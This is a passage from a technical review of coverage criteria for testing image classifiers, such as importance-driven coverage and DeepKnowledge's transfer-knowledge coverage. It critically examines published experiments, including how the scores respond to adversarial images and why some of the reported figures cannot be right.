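To check the ranking, they altered the pixels most relevant to each decision and measured how much the selected neurons' activations changed. In LeNet-5, the average distance was 4.18, compared with 0.93 for the same number of random neurons. This is weak evidence that the selected neurons matter more, because relevance tends to rise with activation and neurons with large activations can change by larger amounts. The experiment also used the same relevance method to pick both the pixels and the neurons. A more direct test would be to switch the neurons off and count how many predictions change, as Xie and colleagues did with their critical paths.

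### Turning activations into levels

For each selected neuron, DeepImportance collects the activations on the training set and divides them into clusters of similar values with a standard method, *k*-means. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is calculated for each activation and then averaged:

silhouette = (*B* − *A*) / max(*A*, *B*)

*A* is the average distance to the other values in the same cluster, and *B* is the average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart.

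Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 1, 9 and 10. With the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the average silhouette is 0.89. Splitting 9 and 10 into separate clusters cuts it to 0.44, since a value alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. This neuron therefore gets two levels, low and high. The silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters, so every neuron gets at least two levels, even if its activations form a single clump.

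Clustering avoids the arbitrary equal sections of k-multisection coverage. Gerasimou and colleagues also argue that the clusters correspond to different features of the images, but this is an assumption, because the clusters group activations only by size and a high activation may have several causes.

### Counting combinations of levels

A combination consists of one level for each selected neuron. Each test image covers the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations. If neuron *i* has *L<sub>i</sub>* levels and there are *m* selected neurons:

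importance-driven coverage = (number of combinations reached) / (*L*<sub>1</sub> · *L*<sub>2</sub> · … · *L<sub>m</sub>*)

This solves the problem of the red-nosed clown, provided that the "nose" and "red" neurons are among those selected. Each neuron has two levels, so the pair has four combinations. An ordinary face produces high "nose" and low "red", and a red car produces the reverse, so these two pictures cover 50% of the combinations. For the clown, both activations are high, which raises coverage to 75%.

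The score is the fraction of a fixed number of targets that the tests reach, so it has the three properties that Kim and colleagues require, without needing NLC's rule of ignoring some tests.

The main difficulty is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons selected. In Gerasimou and colleagues' experiments, the selected neurons had two to four levels each. Six neurons gave 64 to 486 combinations, and twelve gave 4,096 to 69,984. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5 would give about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> combinations, even with only two levels per neuron.

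Each image covers exactly one combination, so 10,000 images can cover at most 14% of 69,984 combinations. The MNIST test set covered 58.8% of LeNet-4's combinations with six neurons, 26.9% with eight and 13.5% with ten. Coverage also varied by layer. With four neurons, it was 33.9% in the first convolutional layer and 86.0% in the fully connected layer.

A missing combination is also hard to act on, because a tester can't tell from a combination such as "high, low, high" what kind of image to add, and there may be no realistic image that produces it. Input distribution coverage, by contrast, can decode a missing target into a picture.

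### Does the score respond to relevant changes?

Gerasimou and colleagues tested whether importance-driven coverage responds more to changes that matter for the network's decision. They made one copy of each test set with noise on the 2% of pixels that were most relevant to the decision, and another with noise on the same number of random pixels. They then added each copy to the original test set, so the two enlarged sets were the same size. These are the scores with six neurons:

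| Network | Original test set | With noise on random pixels added | With noise on relevant pixels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| 20-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2, steering angles | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

For every network, noise on relevant pixels raised importance-driven coverage more than noise on random pixels did. Most of the other criteria tested generally rose more with noise on random pixels, which favours importance-driven coverage. But the difference was only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, while adding the images with random noise raised coverage by 3.4 to 8.5 points, so most of the increase came from adding noisy images of any kind.

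### How DeepKnowledge selects neurons

Missaoui and colleagues keep the clusters and combinations of importance-driven coverage but choose the neurons differently. Their method, DeepKnowledge, works as follows:

1. Take a trained network, such as one that reads MNIST digits.
2. Run the training images through it, then run images from a second dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST, without retraining.
3. For each image, find the most active neuron. The image becomes one of that neuron's preferred inputs.
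4. For each neuron and each dataset, scale the activations for the preferred inputs so that they add up to 1. This gives the neuron two distributions, one per dataset.
5. Measure the distance between the two distributions, and count the preferred inputs in each.
6. Keep the neurons whose distance is in a chosen range and whose count changes in a chosen direction. Select the top 10% to 50% of these candidates as the transfer-knowledge neurons.
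7. Cluster the activations of these neurons on the training set, and count the combinations of levels that the tests reach.

The final score is:

transfer-knowledge coverage (TKC) = (combinations of transfer-knowledge neurons' levels reached) / (all such combinations)

The method needs no labels for the second dataset because it uses only the activations. This helps testers who have many unlabelled images from a new source.

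For step 5, DeepKnowledge uses the Hellinger distance. If *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of item *k* in the two distributions, then:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) · √(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (√*p<sub>k</sub>* − √*q<sub>k</sub>*)²)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. Missaoui and colleagues adapted this step from *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2019), a method for studying language networks. In TX-Ray, the items are words.

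Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to the words "no" and "but". Their shares are 0.64 and 0.36 in encyclopedia articles, and 0.36 and 0.64 in film reviews. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6 for the articles, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the reviews. For each word, the square roots differ by 0.2, so the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04) / √2 = 0.2. If the neuron instead responded only to "shots" in the reviews, the distance would be 1.

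The counts of preferred inputs divide the neurons into three types:

- **Gained** neurons have more preferred inputs in the second dataset than in the training data.
- **Avoided** neurons have fewer.
- **Stable** neurons have the same number in both.

Missaoui and colleagues describe gained neurons as having gained knowledge and avoided neurons as having lost some. But only the images differ between the two runs. The network's weights are the same, so it hasn't learned or forgotten anything. If the two sets of images are the same size, the total number of preferred inputs is also the same, so any gain in one neuron's count is matched by losses in others. If the sizes differ, the counts need adjusting, or most neurons will seem to favour the larger set. The definition of "stable" is also so narrow that a neuron with 500 preferred inputs in one dataset and 501 in the other counts as gained.

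### A different reason for choosing neurons

The earlier criteria are based on which neurons the tests activate, how unusual an input is, or which neurons drive the network's decisions on familiar data. DeepKnowledge is designed to find the neurons that a network can still use when the data change, then check whether the tests exercise them thoroughly. Liu and colleagues instead used neuron activation coverage to estimate how well a whole network would generalise.

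One argument for choosing these neurons is that a network has to rely on them to process new data. If they behave the same way on that data, tests of their behaviour on familiar images should still be informative.

However, a tester looking for failures under shift may care more about the neurons that do not carry over. In the pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token in its X-rays, a neuron that detects the token would be very active on the training scans and much less active on scans from a hospital without tokens. DeepKnowledge would probably class this neuron as avoided and leave it out, even though it causes the failure. Importance-driven coverage would be more likely to include it, because it strongly influences the classifier's output on the training data.

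A neuron that responds similarly to two datasets is also not necessarily useful. A digit network outputs a digit even when it processes a picture of trousers. A neuron that detects vertical edges may respond strongly to both trousers and the digit 1, but this doesn't show that the neuron will help the network read unfamiliar handwriting.

### Matching words and matching images

The Hellinger distance compares two distributions over the same items. Words can serve as these items because a word such as "no" can occur in both an encyclopedia article and a film review. In Rethmeier and colleagues' experiment, one neuron of a network trained on Wikipedia text responded to "no" in both kinds of text and also to "but" in the reviews, and it had a low distance. Another neuron responded to only two words and had a high distance because its responses changed from one kind of text to the other.

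Images don't provide shared items in this way. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, so no image appears in both. If each image is a separate item, the two distributions don't overlap, and the distance is 1 for every neuron with preferred inputs in both datasets. Yet Missaoui and colleagues report distances of up to about 0.25 and recommend neurons with distances between 0.01 and 0.05. They must have matched the images somehow, and the distances depend on how.

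They reason that inputs that most strongly activate the same neuron "can be considered semantically similar". But if all of a neuron's preferred inputs counted as one item, that item would have a share of 1 in both datasets, and the distance would always be 0. The reported distances must come from some rule between these extremes.

For example, pairing images by their position in each list would produce small distances regardless of what the images show. If all images in two lists of equal length had equal shares, the distance would be 0 whether they showed digits, shirts or traffic signs. A more meaningful version could group images from both datasets by visual features and use the groups as the shared items.

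DeepKnowledge also differs from *TX-Ray* in how it handles neurons that have no preferred inputs in one of the datasets, for which the distance is undefined. The code for *TX-Ray* computes the distance only for neurons that have preferred words at both stages, whereas DeepKnowledge sets it to 0 for the others, the value for perfect agreement. DeepKnowledge's recommended range excludes these neurons because it starts above 0.01, but a range that included 0 would count them as carrying over perfectly.

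Rethmeier and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the distances of neurons with different numbers of preferred words. In their network, neurons with few preferred words tended to have larger distances. DeepKnowledge applies the same range to every neuron, and gained neurons by definition have different numbers of preferred inputs in the two datasets.

"Gained" also has a different meaning in the text method, where a gained neuron has no preferred words before a change and some after it. Rethmeier and colleagues fine-tuned their network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and found 85 such neurons out of 1,500. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these neurons could have learned something.

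To find out whether the types matter, they removed groups of neurons from the fine-tuned network and measured the change in its F1 score, which was originally about 80%:

| Neurons removed | Relative change on training reviews | Relative change on test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 740 with no preferred words after fine-tuning | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active of those with preferred words | −3.79% | 0.00% |
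| 20 most active | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 gained | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Removing the gained neurons did the most harm on the test reviews, although they accounted for only 3% of the total activation, compared with 83% for the 20 most active neurons. Removing 85 random neurons would be a useful comparison. Still, removing a group of neurons is a better test of whether it matters than measuring its activity.

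The same approach would suit DeepKnowledge. An experimenter could switch off the transfer-knowledge neurons, measure the drop in accuracy on images from a new source, and compare it with the drop from switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Missaoui and colleagues used retraining instead.

### Retraining on images that activate the selected neurons

They set aside 60% of each ordinary test set for evaluation. From the other 40%, they picked the images that most strongly activated the transfer-knowledge neurons, and used them to retrain the network. For comparison, they retrained it on images chosen in the same way for random neurons, and on adversarial images made with PGD. The table shows accuracy on the evaluation images:

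| Network and data | Before retraining | Random neurons | Transfer-knowledge neurons | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 97.75% | 91.69% | 98.84% | 9.74% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.10% | 98.89% | 99.04% | 9.32% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 84.51% | 84.18% | 85.12% | 19.58% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 99.88% | 10.97% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.77% | 95.56% | 95.90% | 6.69% |

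Retraining on the selected images improved accuracy in all five cases. Missaoui and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons contribute significantly to generalisation, but the experiment doesn't support this.

The adversarial comparison is not a fair baseline. With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy, so most of these networks had effectively stopped working, and any sensible selection of images would look good by comparison. Missaoui and colleagues call the drop unsurprising, but adversarial training doesn't normally cause such a collapse. The adversarially trained network in Crawford and colleagues' study was right most of the time even under attack, and Ilyas and colleagues' networks did far better than guessing after training only on images that appeared mislabelled. The collapse suggests a problem in the retraining, such as incorrect labels, a different pixel scale or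 an unsuitable learning rate.

The comparison with random selection is more useful, although it also has an odd result, since retraining on ordinary digits lowered LeNet-1's accuracy by six percentage points, which should not happen. DeepKnowledge's advantage was small where retraining on the random selection left accuracy nearly unchanged or improved it. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the advantage was 0.15 points, or about nine of the 6,000 evaluation images. On SVHN, it was 0.94 points for LeNet-5 and 0.34 for ResNet18.

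The CIFAR-10 result is hard to believe. An accuracy of 99.88% means the retrained network got only about 7 of the 6,000 evaluation images wrong, compared with 417 before. A few thousand extra images from the same source should not improve a network this much when it had already trained on 50,000.

One possible explanation is that some evaluation images ended up in the retraining set. Missaoui and colleagues report selecting 6,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. But each dataset has 10,000 test images, and the 40% meant for retraining is only 4,000, so the selected images can't all have come from that part.

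Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show that the selected neurons help with new kinds of data, because the evaluation images come from the same source as the training data. Supporting that claim would require measuring accuracy on shifted images, such as digits from another handwriting collection.

### Choosing the settings

Missaoui and colleagues varied the range of Hellinger distance, the type of neuron (gained or stable) and the share of candidates selected, from the top 10% to the top 50%. They recommend gained neurons with distances between 0.01 and 0.05.

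They recommend this setting because it makes full coverage difficult. With stable neurons, coverage of MNIST and SVHN networks was 100% with the top 10% of candidates and stayed there as they added more. With the recommended setting, coverage fell as they added neurons. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it was 82.69% with the top 10% of candidates, 38.76% with the top 20%, and 0.62% with the top 50%.

A criterion that is harder to satisfy isn't necessarily better, though one that reaches 100% too early, as neuron coverage does, is certainly of little use. Adding neurons multiplies the number of combinations, so coverage would tend to fall for almost any group of neurons, including a random one. Justifying the setting would require showing that test sets with higher TKC expose more errors, or more kinds of error, than other test sets of the same size.

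Missaoui and colleagues compared test sets of different sizes. With the top 20% of the candidates, TKC for LeNet-4 rose from 25.75% on a quarter of the MNIST test set to 37.39% on all of it. They take this as evidence that the score detects diversity and correlates with other coverage criteria. But each test set contained the previous one, so the score could not have fallen, and one would expect 7,500 more images of any kind to raise it.

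### The effect of the second dataset

The choice of the second dataset also changes the score. Missaoui and colleagues compared two such datasets for each of three networks, using 800 images from each. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Network and training data | Second dataset | Transfer-knowledge neurons | TKC with the top 30% | TKC with all of them |
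|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 29 | 30.23% | 38.32% |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 71.43% | 49.44% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 24 | 28.89% | 34.30% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 66.67% | 50.13% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | EMNIST | 87 | 39.71% | 8.71% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | GTSRB | 75 | 14.01% | 1.37% |

For LeNet-1, switching from clothing to handwriting more than doubled the score for the top 30% of neurons, although the network and the test images were the same. Part of the reason may be that there were fewer neurons to cover. The top 30% of 29 neurons is about nine, which have at least 512 combinations, while the top 30% of 12 is about four, which may have as few as 16.

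After the change, DeepKnowledge also selected mostly different neurons. Whether a neuron counts as a "transfer-knowledge neuron" therefore depends on the data the tester chooses for the comparison. Testers can base that choice on the kind of data they expect, but if they don't know what to expect, they can't tell whether 30% or 71% is the better estimate of how thorough the tests are.

Missaoui and colleagues advise using a second dataset from the same broad category as the training data, with similar image sizes and colours. This advice makes sense, but their main experiments don't always follow it. They pair handwritten digits with clothing, and SVHN's colour photographs with EMNIST's greyscale handwriting.

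The number of images in the second dataset may also affect TKC. For LeNet-1 with Fashion-MNIST and the top 30% of the candidates, TKC was 0.35% in the main experiments but 30.23% in the comparison with 800 images, although both supposedly used the same settings.

### Scores above the possible maximum

The most serious problem is that many of the published TKC scores are impossible under the paper's own formula. Missaoui and colleagues report two to five levels per neuron. With *n* neurons, there are then at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Each image covers one combination, so for a test set of *N* images:

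coverage ≤ *N* / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

For 14 neurons, there are at least 16,384 combinations, and 10,000 images can cover at most 61% of them. This would require every image to produce a different combination and every neuron to have only two levels, so the real maximum is usually much lower. The following table compares this limit with the scores for the top 10% of the candidates, using the full test sets of 10,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 26,000 for SVHN:

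| Network and data | Neurons | Minimum number of combinations | Highest possible coverage | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 16,384 | 61% | 82.69% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 15 | 32,768 | 31% | 75.00% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 32,768 | 31% | 49.59% |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 17 | 131,072 | 7.6% | 45.27% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 35 | 34 billion | 0.00008% | 70.12% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 35 | 34 billion | 0.00008% | 38.69% |

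All six scores are above the limit, and for LeNet-5 on SVHN the reported score is over 900,000 times too high.

The paper gives some of the counts behind these percentages, including 86 and 104 for the 14 neurons of ResNet18. These are probably the number of combinations reached and the total, although they look like a range, because 86/104 is 82.69%, exactly the reported coverage. A total of 104 is far below 16,384, but it is also too large to be the sum of the neurons' levels, since 14 neurons with at most five levels each have at most 70.

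For the top 50% of the candidates, or 73 neurons, the numbers are 11,994 covered combinations and 1,934,664 in total. Their ratio is 0.62%, which again matches the reported score. But 73 neurons have at least 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> combinations, far more than that total. The total can't be the number of combinations that occurred during training either, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The 11,994 is also impossible if each image covers only one combination, because there are only 10,000 test images.

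Some scores in the comparison of second datasets break another rule, that adding a neuron to a group can never raise the share of combinations covered. Each old combination splits into several new ones, and the tests can reach these only if they had already reached the old one. Yet TKC for LeNet-1 with Fashion-MNIST rises from 30.23% with the top 30% of the neurons to 38.32% with all of them. A change in the levels between the two measurements could explain the rise, but TKC for all 29 neurons still could not exceed about 0.002%.

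By contrast, Missaoui and colleagues' measurements of importance-driven coverage fit the formula for the LeNet networks. With four neurons, the scores are 12.5%, 18.75% and 25%, or exactly 2, 3 and 4 out of 16 combinations. With six neurons, the MNIST test set covers 3.12% of the combinations in their LeNet-4, but 58.8% in the original study by Gerasimou and colleagues. A different layer or a different trained network may explain part of the gap, but the two studies can't be compared directly.

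The published instructions for a related tool, *DeepKnowledge @Designtime & @Runtime version*, explain how to install it and run it on test images or video frames, but not how it counts combinations. The experiments may have used a different rule from the one in the paper. If so, the scores could still be useful, but they are not the percentages that the formula defines. The same doubt applies to the increases in TKC that Missaoui and colleagues report for adversarial images.

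The criterion would be much more practical if tests had to cover only the combinations of levels within each pair of neurons. With two levels per neuron, there are 364 such combinations for 14 neurons and 2,380 for 35. A single image would cover 91 of the 364, or 595 of the 2,380, so an ordinary test set could cover a large share of them. Input distribution coverage already limits the size of its combinations in this way.

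## How well the scores detect adversarial images

Most published results on adversarial images, including all those for DeepKnowledge, come from adding the images to a test set and checking whether the test set's coverage rises. Fewer studies score each image separately, as a detector has to.

### Doubling the MNIST test set

Ma and colleagues doubled the MNIST test set by adding an adversarial version of every image. They did this with four attacks: FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. These are the scores for LeNet-5:

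| Criterion | Test set alone | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 68.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| Neuron boundary | 8.6% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| Strong neuron activation | 14.9% | 16.4% | 20.2% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| Top-1 neuron | 49.3% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,684 | 19,361 | 19,215 | 19,201 | 19,157 |

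They conclude that their criteria capture the difference between ordinary and adversarial images, but they did not test 10,000 extra ordinary digits for comparison. Those digits would probably have come close to doubling the count of top-3 patterns too, because the original 10,000 images produced 9,684 different patterns (last row).

As the CW column shows, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the test set did not change strong neuron activation coverage, which is a problem for using coverage to detect attacks. JSMA had the largest effect on this score, but it only raised the number of neurons above their training range from 40 to 63. Most of these neurons were barely out of range. If we count only neurons that exceed their training maximum by at least a full standard deviation, the total is 6 for the test set alone, 7 with FGSM or BIM, 9 with JSMA and 6 with CW.

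Adding the adversarial images barely changed plain neuron coverage at any of the four thresholds Ma and colleagues tried. They treat this as a defect. It would be a defect in a detector, but it is less clearly one in a measure of test quality, because an adversarial image of a 7 still looks like a 7 and may well activate the same neurons.

### Which attacks raise coverage

In their 2018 study of surprise adequacy, Kim and colleagues added adversarial images to the CIFAR-10 test set in batches of 1,000, with each batch made by a different attack. Two of the attacks were versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the predicted label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and so pushes the image further into the wrong class.

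| Criterion | Test set alone | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neuron activation | 12.6% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 47.1% | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Neuron boundary | 6.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.8% |
| k-multisection, *k* = 1,000 | 28.8% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| Distance-based surprise | 66.2% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
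| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 26.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

Strong neuron activation coverage rose by 35 points, 33 of which came from BIM-B. JSMA and CW came after BIM-B, so it may already have reached some of the targets they would have covered. But BIM-A came before BIM-B and added only 0.1 points, even though the network misclassifies both kinds of BIM image. The increase therefore seems to depend on how far the attack drives the activations, rather than on misclassification.

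### A comparison with noisy images

Gerasimou and colleagues ran a better version of the experiment for importance-driven coverage. Besides four adversarial sets, they made a set with random noise, of which the networks still classified 97.4% correctly on average. They added each set to the MNIST test set in turn. With six neurons, the scores were:

| Network | Test set alone | With noise | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
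|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 36.3% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 37.9% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 66.5% | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

Every attack raised the score more than the noise did, and the same was true with eight neurons. This held even for CW, which tends to make much fainter changes than noise of this strength. By contrast, two older criteria, k-multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage, rose more with the noisy images than with the CW images on all three networks. On LeNet-1, for example, the noise raised boundary coverage from 15.1% to 25.0%, while CW raised it only to 16.6%.

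This is the best evidence that a coverage criterion responds to attacks in particular, but the differences are small. Six neurons gave at most 486 combinations in these experiments, so the 0.8-point difference between CW and noise on LeNet-4 is at most about four combinations. We also can't tell how many adversarial images produced new combinations, and a detector that flags new combinations would miss any that didn't.

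### What happens to transfer-knowledge coverage

Missaoui and colleagues added adversarial images generated with FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD, equal in number to 30% of the original test set. With the top 20% of the candidate neurons, TKC for LeNet-4 on MNIST rose from 37.39% to between 49.66% and 51.11%, depending on the attack. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it rose from 38.76% to about 45%, and for LeNet-5 on SVHN it rose from 17.88% to at most 19.21%.

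The next table shows the increases in percentage points, from the attack with the smallest effect to the one with the largest:

| Network and data | TKC, top 20% | TKC, top 30% | k-multisection, *k* = 10 | Neuron boundary | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 1.7 to 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 to 14.4 | 30.1 to 38.0 | 0 |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 12.3 to 13.7 | 6.8 to 7.3 | 16.9 to 22.0 | 25.2 to 32.1 | 0 |
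| LeNet-5, SVHN | 0.6 to 1.3 | below 0.1 | 6.6 to 17.3 | 0.9 to 23.8 | 0.4 to 4.6 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 to 8.4 | below 0.2 | 15.0 to 21.4 | 3.7 to 37.1 | 0.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 6.2 to 6.4 | below 0.1 | 20.8 to 38.6 | 15.6 to 28.8 | −4.6 to 4.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the effect almost disappears when the share of neurons increases from 20% to 30%. For ResNet18, TKC at the 30% setting was 25.57% before the attacks and between 25.57% and 25.63% after them. A tester who chose this setting would conclude that adversarial images do not affect TKC.

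The choice of attacks also favours DeepKnowledge. BIM, MIM and PGD are all iterative versions of FGSM, and the four attacks had nearly the same effect on TKC within each network. The tests did not include CW, which barely changed several of the older criteria. The conclusion that DeepKnowledge helps to detect adversarial attacks "in general" therefore goes well beyond the four related attacks tested.

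Some of the published scores fall after adversarial images are added, which can't be right because none of these measures can fall when a test set grows. Neuron coverage for ResNet18 reportedly fell from 71.78% to 67.21% with BIM, strong neuron activation coverage for LeNet-5 on SVHN from 39.28% to 13.80% with MIM, and likelihood-based surprise coverage for ResNet18 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The entries may be typing errors, or coverage may have been measured on a set that didn't contain all the original images, in which case the other comparisons are unreliable too. Many of the TKC scores also exceed the maximum that the formula allows.

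### The claimed 10-point improvement

In their abstract, Missaoui and colleagues report that DeepKnowledge improves on other coverage criteria by up to 10 percentage points in detecting adversarial attacks. DeepKnowledge scores whole test sets rather than single images, so their experiments don't measure a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

The claim may refer to how much the scores rise. Four attacks on each of five combinations of network and data give 20 cases to compare. At the 20% setting, TKC rose more than neuron coverage in 18 of them. But k-multisection coverage rose more than TKC in all 20, neuron boundary coverage in 18 and strong neuron activation coverage in 17. Where TKC rose the most, by 13.7 points, these three criteria rose by 17, 25 and 34 points. So TKC's advantage is over the criteria that hardly respond to attacks, and on this reading several criteria from 2018 are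 better "detectors" than DeepKnowledge.

A larger rise wouldn't make a criterion a better detector anyway, unless clean images caused a smaller one. The paper has no control designed for this, but Missaoui and colleagues did measure TKC on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of each clean test set. The effect of the last clean quarter can serve as a rough comparison. These are the increases in percentage points:

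| Network and data | Last clean quarter, top 20% | Adversarial images, top 20% | Last clean quarter, top 30% | Adversarial images, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 2.06 | 12.27 to 13.72 | 0.99 | 6.80 to 7.31 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 1.94 | 0.55 to 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 8.13 to 8.40 | 2.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.89 | 6.23 to 6.38 | 2.63 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

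On SVHN at the 20% setting, the last quarter of the clean test set raised TKC more than any of the attacks did. The adversarial set was larger, with about 7,800 images to the quarter's 6,500, which favours the attacks, but it was added after the whole test set, when fewer combinations were left to find. The second, third and fourth clean quarters added 3.58, 2.48 and 1.94 points, so a fifth set of that size might have added about 1.5. That is still slightly more than the strongest attack added, with fewer images.

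DeepKnowledge looks much better on MNIST. At both settings, adversarial digits raised TKC by at least six times as much as the last quarter of the clean images, more than the difference in the number of images can explain. On CIFAR-10 the result depended on the setting. With the top 20% of neurons, adversarial images had a far larger effect than clean ones. With the top 30%, clean images had the larger effect, and for ResNet18 they added about 40 times as much. Since nobody knows in advance which setting to trust, a rise in TKC on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of an attack.

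A detector based on TKC could raise an alarm whenever an image reaches a combination that no earlier test had reached. Clean images would trigger alarms too, as the last clean quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set shows. Also, once an adversarial image had set off the alarm, its combination would count as covered, so a second image with the same combination would pass.

### Raising coverage without causing errors

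If adversarial images work by reaching activations that training left uncovered, altering images to raise coverage should also cause errors. *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) tested this with a new coverage score. The score measures how evenly each neuron's activations are spread over a fixed range, and the network's coverage is the average over its neurons. Unlike a count of active neurons, this score changes smoothly as the pixels change, so a gradient search can raise it directly.

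The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on altered images. In the last row, the search is designed both to cause errors and to raise coverage, with a weight of 100 on coverage.

| Change to the images | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Random noise | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Raising coverage | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| PGD | 24% | 7% | 13% |
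| PGD and raising coverage | 90% | 88% | 79% |

Altering images to raise coverage lowered accuracy by at most three points, while PGD made the networks misclassify most images. Adding the coverage term to PGD made the attack almost harmless. That isn't surprising given the term's large weight, but it shows that raising coverage and causing errors lead to different images. A detector that flagged an image whenever coverage rose would reject many images that the network classifies correctly.

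Piat and colleagues also trained networks to have high coverage, to see whether this would protect them. Accuracy under PGD rose from 24% to 47% on SVHN and from 13% to 28% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on PGD images reached 88% and 71%. They conclude that there is no clear correlation between coverage and robustness, which is a little harsh given that accuracy under PGD roughly doubled. However, the same training lowered accuracy on images altered to raise coverage, from 92% to 76% on SVHN and from 81% to 58% on CIFAR-10.

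### Perturbed images that keep their label

A successful attack alters an image's pixels in an unusual way and makes the network misclassify the image. To find out whether a criterion responds to the alteration or to the misclassification, an experimenter needs a noise control, a set of images altered about as much as the adversarial ones but still classified correctly. If the score rises just as much for the control, it is responding to the alteration.

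Yuan and colleagues built such a set for CIFAR-10 when they introduced NLC. They chose 1,000 test images at random and added PGD or CW perturbations that did not change the network's prediction. They measured how much the set increased coverage beyond the level already reached with the training data. Under a good criterion, they expected coverage to increase because the images are varied, but by less than with the full test set, because that has ten times as many images and includes some that the network misclassifies.

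| Network | Criterion | 10,000 ordinary test images | 1,000 PGD images with label kept | 1,000 CW images with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Distance-based surprise | 146 buckets | 463 buckets | 0 buckets |
| | Neuron boundary | 0 points | 0 points | 3.33 points |
| | NLC | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| VGG16 | Distance-based surprise | 253 buckets | 1,295 buckets | 52 buckets |
| | Neuron boundary | 0.27 points | 0 points | 2.06 points |
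| | NLC | 404 | 48 | 36 |
| MobileNetV2 | Distance-based surprise | 148 buckets | 427 buckets | 0 buckets |
| | Neuron boundary | 0 points | 0 points | 1.12 points |
| | NLC | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Only NLC matched the expected order in every case. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the other criteria react to the dissimilarity that the perturbations cause, not to errors.

This is convincing for two of the results. For distance-based surprise coverage, 1,000 harmless PGD images filled three to five times as many buckets as 10,000 ordinary images. On ResNet50, 1,000 harmless CW images raised boundary coverage by 3.33 points, nearly as much as the 3.94 points from roughly 49,000 successful CW images made from the training data.

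But the expected order is a strange test of detection. Yuan and colleagues count it as a failure that boundary coverage did not respond to the harmless PGD images, although this is the right result for a noise control. Nearly 10,000 successful PGD images made from test images raised boundary coverage by 9.17 points on ResNet50, 12.40 on VGG16 and 2.30 on MobileNetV2. Boundary coverage therefore separated successful PGD attacks from harmless changes, but it failed against CW.

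NLC's success is partly due to the different sizes of the sets. In the experiment with noisy copies on ImageNet, using ten times as many images made the increase in NLC about eight to ten times as large. If the same holds here, 10,000 harmless PGD images would have scored between 1.6 and 2.0 on ResNet50, above the ordinary test set's 1.0. Successful PGD images made from the test set scored 8.6, so NLC probably does rise more with successful attacks, but measuring how much more would require a control of equal size.

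### Are harmless perturbations useless as tests?

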